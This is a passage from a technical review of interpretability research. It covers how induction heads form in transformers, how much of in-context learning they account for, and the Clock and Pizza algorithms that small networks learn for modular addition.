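If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, or about 90 times as fast. Each part improves slowly while the others are poor, which causes a long plateau. Each improvement then speeds up the rest. Singh and colleagues used a version of this example with lists of numbers in place of a, b and c.

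In this network, the difficulty of matching and copying depended on the data, whereas most earlier work had treated matching as difficult and copying as easy. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the matching, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. Two models can therefore form induction heads equally late for different reasons.

The network also had more induction heads than it needed. The strongest of the eight heads in the second layer reached about 98% accuracy on its own, and the other seven together did about as well. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. When the researchers left only one head active throughout training, it always learned the task, though later than the full set. Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed the induction heads through many-to-many connections. Two networks could therefore go through the same phase change and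 still differ in which heads perform induction and how they connect.

### A simpler strategy comes first

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. Every training sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the odds from the sequence itself. With k states, a good estimate of the chance that j follows i is

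(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far and Nᵢ is the number of times anything has. If there are three states and i has occurred four times, followed by j on three of them, the estimate is 4/7. The trained transformers came close to this by attending to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one.

The models reached this solution in stages. At first they gave all states equal probability. Next they counted how often each state had occurred, ignoring the order, and then they switched quickly to counting pairs. The network that Singh and colleagues trained also used what occurred in the context before it used the order. It first used the labels present in the input and only later learned which label belonged to which character.

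Learning the first strategy seems to delay the second. When Edelman and colleagues changed the chains so that simple counts no longer helped, the transformers found the pair-counting solution sooner, even when tested on the original chains. The simpler strategy seems to come first because it is easier to find. Networks can therefore share an order of development without each stage preparing for the next.

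### Why the previous-token step can be abrupt

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a mathematical theory of the first part of the circuit. They studied a single attention layer whose task is to output the previous token at every position. In their theory, its attention pattern is a mixture of two simple ones:

A = (1 − s) · U + s · S

U spreads attention evenly over all positions, S puts all of it on the previous token, and s ranges from 0 to 1. The theory gives the most probable value of s after training on a given number of sequences. This value balances the fit to the data against a preference for small weights.

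With softmax, as in ordinary transformers, nearly even attention and copying are competing solutions. In the main example, nearly even attention is more probable until there are about 300 training sequences, when the best solution jumps to copying. Networks trained in the usual way jumped at the same point. With linear attention, a variant without softmax, the copying pattern grew gradually, so the suddenness is partly due to the architecture.

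This jump appears when comparing separate networks trained on data sets of different sizes, so it is not quite the same as a jump during one training run. Lavie and colleagues also used random tokens and left out the second layer. Their result adds to the account of Singh and colleagues without replacing it. The previous-token step can emerge abruptly by itself, but in the two-layer network a phase change remained even when the researchers supplied that step ready-made.

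### Predicting the date

If the phase change is regular, it should be possible to predict. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with different batch sizes (the number of passages a model reads before each update of its weights) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each passage). They took the start of the rise in the best head's prefix-matching score as the moment of formation. The number of updates before that moment was roughly

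U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the batch size, C is the context size and T is about 574,000. A model that reads 16 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time should begin to form induction heads after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many.

Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed, across a range of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. In each of six settings, three seeds gave similar formation times, a consistency that Olsson and colleagues could not test with single runs.

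The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers depend on the batch and context sizes, and the tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The formula is also less accurate for the models of Olsson and colleagues. Their small models were trained on about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens. For these settings the formula predicts roughly 370 million tokens, but they reported 1 to 3 billion. Some of the gap may come from measuring the start of the rise instead of the whole change, and some from differences in vocabulary or in how quickly the learning rate rose. The constant T probably varies between training recipes.

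The formula explains why models of very different sizes changed at around the same point in training in the original study. Olsson and colleagues gave them all the same context size and, early in training, the same number of tokens per update. Induction heads don't form at the same point in every training run, but the timing may depend predictably on the training set-up.

### Text that repeats itself

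An induction head is useful only if the text repeats itself. Natural text repeats itself in clusters, so a rare name may be absent from thousands of pages and then occur ten times on one. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, call this burstiness. They tested its effect with handwritten characters whose labels stayed the same throughout training, so that a model could either memorise the labels or read them from the examples in the input. In the bursty inputs, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times.

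The more bursty inputs there were, the better the transformers labelled new characters from examples, and the worse they remembered the old ones. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, since each became rarer and harder to memorise. Giving a character several possible labels also had this effect. Most models were good at only one of the two strategies, but they managed both when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Many natural languages are close to this.

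Chan and colleagues measured what the models could do and did not look for induction heads. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the effects of the data in a minimal attention-only network. Architecture also mattered, because older recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, did not learn from the examples. Attention is not necessary, though, since Mamba learns its own form of induction from ordinary text.

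Aoyama and colleagues measured more exactly how much repetition a language model needs. They separated the frequency of opportunities, F, from their reliability, R. F is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same passage, and R is how often the token that followed it the first time follows it again. They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. According to the curve they fitted to the results, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 when

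R = 0.156 · F^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the earlier continuation has to return about 37% of the time if a tenth of tokens offer an opportunity, and about 89% of the time if only a hundredth do. Reliability matters more than frequency, since induction heads formed when F was 0.1 and R was 0.9 but not when F was 0.9 and R was 0.1, even though both texts contained the same number of completed repeats.

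On natural text, induction heads never formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for repeats. They also failed to form when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. In fully artificial text, prefix matching never appeared if each token was independent of the one before, however often pairs repeated. Other measures did show partial induction in these models.

### Which texts do the teaching

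Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to individual training texts in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated the influence of a text z on a head as

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the text, f measures the head's behaviour, and ∇ gives the rate at which each changes with the head's weights. H is an approximate table of second derivatives, which corrects for how strongly the weights interact. The result estimates how f would change if the text counted for slightly more in training.

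The most influential texts were full of repetition. They included LaTeX and XML files, computer code, database rows and strings of meaningless characters. To check the estimates, the researchers retrained the models. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating these texts brought it forward. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way.

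No particular text seems to trigger the change. Influential texts were spread evenly over training, and those from earlier or later stages worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period when the heads were forming. This makes it less likely that Olsson and colleagues' models changed together because they had reached the same point in the training data.

Induction scores kept rising even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts during that period. The models had already trained on the full data before then, so this doesn't show that a twentieth of the data would be enough from the start. But the result is roughly consistent with the formula for when induction heads form, under which a batch 20 times smaller should need only about three times as many updates, because 20^0.37 is about 3.

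The same kinds of text helped models of different sizes. A language model wrote programs to generate text with the patterns that the researchers had found using the smallest Pythia model. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the training period by 10% to 16% in all four models. For the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own most influential examples.

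### Fading, and heads copied along with their layers

Learning from context can also fade. In some of Chan and colleagues' experiments, models first relied on the examples in the input and later shifted towards memorised labels. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weights Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for rare handwritten characters, where the ability appeared at first but faded as training data grew. These studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the heads disappeared. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the gain from context lasted to the end of training, perhaps because ordinary text always contains new names and phrases that a model can't have memorised.

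In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that how a model acquires its layers affects this balance. They compared ordinary transformers with "grown" ones, which start shallow and repeatedly duplicate a block of layers during training, and "looped" ones, which run the same block several times. When a character's label was fixed, all the models first learned from context and then lost some of that ability as they memorised. The grown and looped models kept more of it than an ordinary 12-layer model, but memorised less.

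When labels changed with every input, so that memorising could not help, the grown and looped models learned earlier than the 12-layer model. An ordinary four-layer model also learned earlier, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from starting shallow. All of the models were close to 100% accuracy by the end of training, so the difference would not have shown in a comparison of the finished models.

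Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads back through training in language models with a final depth of 36 layers. In the grown model, these twelve descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten came from two of those four, which were already strong induction heads before the first duplication. Most of the twelve had therefore not formed from scratch, although each copy could change after duplication. The strong heads also recurred every four layers, the size of the duplicated block, and this pattern was absent from the ordinary model. Finding the same kind of head in many layers of a grown model is therefore weak evidence that training tends to produce it repeatedly, because most of these heads were copied when the network was enlarged.

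## How much of in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Other researchers have since tested this by removing the heads from trained models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

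In the first sense, in-context learning means that a model predicts tokens better late in a text than near the start, because it has more text to draw on. Researchers usually measure this by the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, D = L(50) − L(500), called the token-loss difference.

The second is few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, it should continue "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Researchers usually measure few-shot learning by the share of such prompts that the model completes correctly.

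Olsson and colleagues chose the first meaning because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the two to go together on average, but acknowledged that a general measure of loss can't isolate particular abilities.

Removing a component can affect a model's overall loss and D, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, differently. Suppose these losses are 3.0 and 2.6, so D is 0.4. If removing a component raises the loss by 0.5 at every token, the model gets much worse but D stays at 0.4. If removing another raises the loss by 0.3 only at the 500th token, it does less harm overall, but D falls to 0.1. How much copying helps also depends on the text. It helps a great deal with a novel that keeps repeating its characters' names, but it can't produce "Cairo" if the word isn't in the prompt.

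### Six lines of evidence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes six arguments and grades each separately for small and large models. The table shows the grades for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in the first sense. A dash means the paper gives no grade.

| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
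| The heads form when in-context learning improves | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | – |
| The same heads also perform more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility |
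| The known mechanism should help prediction | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | analogy |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Attention heads are the only components that could produce in-context learning in these models, so the effect of removing one is fairly easy to interpret. But in models with MLPs, some in-context learning could come from heads and MLPs working together. Olsson and colleagues had no head-removal experiments for their large models.

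For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relied partly on examples. One head in a model with 13 billion parameters copied random tokens but also matched abstract patterns. In one test, the model read lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Evenly spread attention would have put about a quarter there, because there were four types of line.

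The timing evidence could have another explanation. Olsson and colleagues point out that the phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. That would let it form induction heads, but also other circuits that contribute to in-context learning. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for such circuits. A constant token-loss difference after the phase change also doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same.

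### Removing heads from larger models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied few-shot learning in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model with 4,608 attention heads. They estimated each head's importance for 14 language tasks by measuring how sensitive the model's error was to the head's output. Then they removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. When they used a single ranking for all tasks and gave the model five examples, removing 60% of the heads lowered average accuracy only from 59% to 57%.

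Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to be among the important ones, which supports the idea that induction heads do more than copy. But the model's total prefix-matching score began to fall steeply once 40% of the heads were removed, well before accuracy did. The model could therefore lose some of its capacity for induction with little loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues say they do not claim a causal link.

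In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with those heads' average outputs on unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

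Some of the tasks used patterns that are rare in ordinary text. In one, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to tell pairs such as a fruit and an animal from pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give about 50%.

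| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The top heads clearly mattered more than random ones, but their effect varied with the model and the task. With 3% of heads removed, Llama-3-8B performed at chance on the letter task, while InternLM2-20B still got nearly three-quarters right.

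For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In sentiment analysis, removing the top heads eliminated the benefit, but in hate speech detection it did not reduce the benefit much more than removing random ones.

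They also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar to the current token. In Llama-3-8B, this did nearly as much damage on the letter task as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, it did more damage. Blocking the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, while removing them lowered it to 72.5%. A blocked head still has to attend somewhere, so it may add misleading information, whereas a removed head adds only a constant.

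The speech model that Pouw and colleagues studied also depended on induction heads to learn from examples. The example sentences shared no words with the new sentence, so the model could not succeed by copying whole words.

These experiments are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning. But a head can do more than one thing, and few-shot learning may depend on some other function of the same heads.

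### Heads that carry a description of the task

One such function is to carry a compact description of the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to find heads that do this. Take a task such as giving opposites, with the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". Researchers first record a head's average output over many prompts of this kind. Then they shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer show the task. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its recorded average and see whether "small" becomes more likely:

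score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

If the score is high, the head's average output contains information about the task that the shuffled prompt lacks. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs is called a function vector. Researchers can add this vector to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt without useful examples, and check whether the model performs the task anyway.

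*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding function vectors to shuffled prompts recovered most of the models' few-shot accuracy, except in Pythia-2.8B.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, and in most models the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, while the induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. Removing induction heads may therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

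### Removing one kind and sparing the other

To separate the effects of induction heads from those of function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads "with exclusion". When they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, they skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples each. They had used other tasks to find the function-vector heads.

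Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had also found. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. With exclusion, in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size, and was small in the smallest model.

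The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with at least 345 million parameters, it fell more when the researchers removed induction heads, though this gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think they disagreed with earlier researchers mainly because of the choice of measure.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The researchers identified these heads by their effect on few-shot answers, but identified induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are more likely to matter for few-shot tasks, even new ones. The exclusion is also incomplete, because a head at the 95th percentile for induction still counts as a pure function-vector head.

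Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking experiment doesn't separate the effects of induction heads from those of function-vector heads either. It stopped the colon before each answer from attending to earlier answers, and a function-vector head that gathers information about the task from those answers would lose its input too.

### Redundancy and compensation

If several heads do the same job, removing one may have little effect because the others still do it. Olsson and colleagues noted that the rescaling step before a transformer's output can also hide the loss of one of several similar heads.

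Saldaña Ulloa tested single heads in eight small models on a simple copying task. In every model, the best head's prefix-matching score was between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Saldaña Ulloa then compared the damage from setting the output of each model's best head to zero with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the best head did significantly more damage in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 models. A nearly perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on that head, even for copying.

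Removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The larger drop doesn't show that the MLP copies anything, because removing an entire MLP block from a model with only six layers probably disrupts much of what the model does.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang removed the five strongest induction heads from each model at once. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repeated blocks of random tokens. The effect was smallest in GPT-2-large and GPT-2-medium, consistent with the weak effects Saldaña Ulloa found in the GPT-2 family. Other parts of GPT-2 may compensate unusually well for the removed heads. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also has a second kind of induction head, which works with positions and needs no previous-token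 head, but neither Saldaña Ulloa nor Wang tested whether one kind compensates for the other.

Wang also removed the larger group of connected heads that included the induction heads. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the damage from removing them plus the damage from removing the rest of the group was well over the damage from removing the whole group. One would expect this if the two parts depended on each other in sequence, because removing either would stop both from working. If they were backups for each other, the sum should be smaller than the damage from removing the whole group, because removing either part alone would do little. The same kind of head can therefore be indispensable in one model and easy to replace in another.

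Redundancy weakens the case against induction heads, but it can't easily explain all of Yin and Steinhardt's results. They removed up to a fifth of each model's heads, which should have included most of the obvious backups. But they always kept the top function-vector heads, many of which have fairly high induction scores. These heads might have taken over some of the matching.

### Induction as a stepping stone

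Induction heads might matter for few-shot learning mainly because they help function-vector heads form. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared.

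Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training. One is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which work better and so replace them. The other is that these heads perform both functions at the end of training, but have lower induction scores because their attention is more spread out. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation, since function-vector heads with low induction scores are important in their own right. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction isn't a necessary stage for every head.

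Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by training a model with little reward for copying. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the passage, they ignored the model's error on the second token. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. They called the method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They then compared a billion-parameter Hapax model with an ordinary one trained on the same data.

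After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the Hapax model with 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal alone doesn't explain the difference. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head did in the Hapax model, and it developed gradually.

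The Hapax model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers can't be copied, it averaged 19.5% with five examples, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, however, the right answer can also be the answer to one of the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The difference was largest for tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Some of the ordinary model's apparent few-shot ability therefore came from repeating answers in the prompt.

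Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads formed in the Hapax model too. This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. Induction heads could still play a smaller role, because the Hapax model retained some prefix matching. The main comparison used one seed, though two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

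The token-loss difference improved suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in the Hapax model. But when Şahin and colleagues measured it only on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models scored about the same. Much of the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads was therefore probably better copying.

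### The same heads with a different share of the work

A circuit can appear in every model studied but contribute more to a behaviour in some models than in others. In Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, the strongest induction scores were similar across model sizes, but removing induction heads affected few-shot accuracy much less in the larger models. They take this as evidence against strong versions of universality. The result is still consistent with the claim that induction heads recur across models, even if some models rely on them less.

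Besides size, the type of model affects how much induction heads matter. Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison on their ordinary, grown and looped language models, which they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. In all three, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. But when they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

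They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, so most of it cancels out of the token-loss difference. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing through the text. It eventually became the larger in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model removing function-vector heads still did more damage even at late tokens.

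## Modular addition: one circuit or several?

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can write down the whole algorithm a network has learned, whereas they still can't fully explain the image and language models in the earlier cases. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after ten is one, because (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1. There are only n² possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them, and the networks are small enough that they can train hundreds.

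### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but took about 10,000 passes through the data to answer the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The finished network places each number on a circle. Number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n and k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle. The network then adds the two angles using school trigonometry:

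cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Ten is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.866), and three is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The formulas give cos w(a + b) = 0.866 and sin w(a + b) = 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, so a little noise could cause a mistake. A second circle with k = 5, on which each hour is 150 degrees, gives those neighbours −0.866. When the two scores are added, the correct answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.

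The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 distinct frequencies available. The formulas require products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Two of the four attention heads helped to compute these products, because both their attention and the values they copied varied as waves. The MLP neurons completed the calculation. A sum of the five score formulas explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

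### The seed chooses the frequencies

Four more networks with different seeds used the same method but only three or four frequencies each. The five networks used 17 different frequencies in total, three of which appeared in two networks. That is about the overlap one would expect if each network's frequencies were chosen at random.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Doubling every number mod 113 preserves sums, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but it turns a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 28. Since 113 is prime, for any two frequencies there is a multiplier that turns one into the other. So no frequency is better than the rest, just as no angle is special for a curve detector.

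*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the seed determines which frequency each neuron learns. The researchers trained a simpler network, with one layer of 512 neurons, to add numbers mod 23. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of all 11 frequencies. The stronger a frequency is, and the better aligned its waves are in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, the faster it grows, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron. The researchers proved this for a simplified network with small starting weights and squaring in place of the ReLU.

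This network was wide enough for every frequency to dominate in at least one neuron, so a new seed would change which neuron has which frequency but not the overall set. The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn every frequency. Adding a trained embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

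### From clocks to shuffles

Chughtai and colleagues extended the question to other tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Modular addition is an example of composition in a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another group. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network has to output.

Their proposed algorithm uses what mathematicians call a representation. This assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The score for answer c is

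score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, c⁻¹ exactly undoes the combined operation. The product is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

A group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any subset that is sufficient for the task. For shuffles of five objects, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which is +1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for any other. The sign rules out half of the possible answers. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices and can identify the answer by itself.

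Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found evidence of their algorithm in all of them. They then trained 50 MLPs on permutations of five objects, changing only the seed. Most often a network learned two representations, typically the sign and standard representations, but some learned others or more than two. None learned the representation with six-by-six matrices. Networks consistently learned the sign representation early, but the order of the others varied. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

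The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, because the networks shared an algorithm but carried it out with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

The results for shuffles are better evidence against strong universality than the varying frequencies in modular addition. Relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another, but no relabelling can turn the sign representation, which is a single number, into a four-by-four matrix. Which representations a network learns isn't completely arbitrary, since some appear far more often than others. But networks learned the standard representation more often than a more efficient close relative, which performs better for the same total size of weights.

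Researchers dispute even the claim that all these networks use one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues report that in 2024 Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reached a different explanation, in which the networks work with cosets. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the hours 1, 4, 7 and 10 form a coset because they all leave remainder 1 when divided by 3.

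The disagreement is possible partly because most of what the neurons do fits more than one description. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the matrix product ρ(ab) explained only 11% of the variance of the neurons that used the standard representation. Yet removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The product is clearly necessary, but this result doesn't show how the neurons compute it.

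### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a second algorithm for modular addition. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers mod 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and usually placed the numbers on circles.

They called the method of adding angles the Clock. Constant attention can't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, so a network without trained attention needs another way to combine the inputs. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

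midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For each answer, all the midpoints lie on or near one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in. This requires doubling the midpoint's angle, which the network can do approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

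The two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: score(c) = cos w(a + b − c)
Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. On the 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whose points are almost opposite each other. The Pizza can't solve 10 + 4 or 11 + 5 on this circle because both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their answers are different (2 and 4).

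A network can compensate by using several circles, because inputs that are opposite on one are usually closer on another. He et al. calculated how well this can work in their own network, which adds the inputs before they reach the neurons and has a similar extra factor. When every frequency is evenly represented, the output peaks at the correct answer, with two peaks half as high at twice each input. For 3 + 5 mod 23, the main peak is at 8 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 10. The network therefore answers correctly even though each neuron's contribution is distorted.

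Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output changes when each input's embedding changes slightly. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two effects should be the same and the measure should be 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so the measure should be lower.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, is

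q = (average over d of the spread of correct scores among pairs with a − b = d) / (spread of correct scores among all pairs)

where spread means standard deviation. If the score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs, pairs at the same distance have similar scores and q is close to 0. The table shows the results for one network of each kind. For the last row, the researchers kept only the three most important circles in the embedding.

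| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Trained attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

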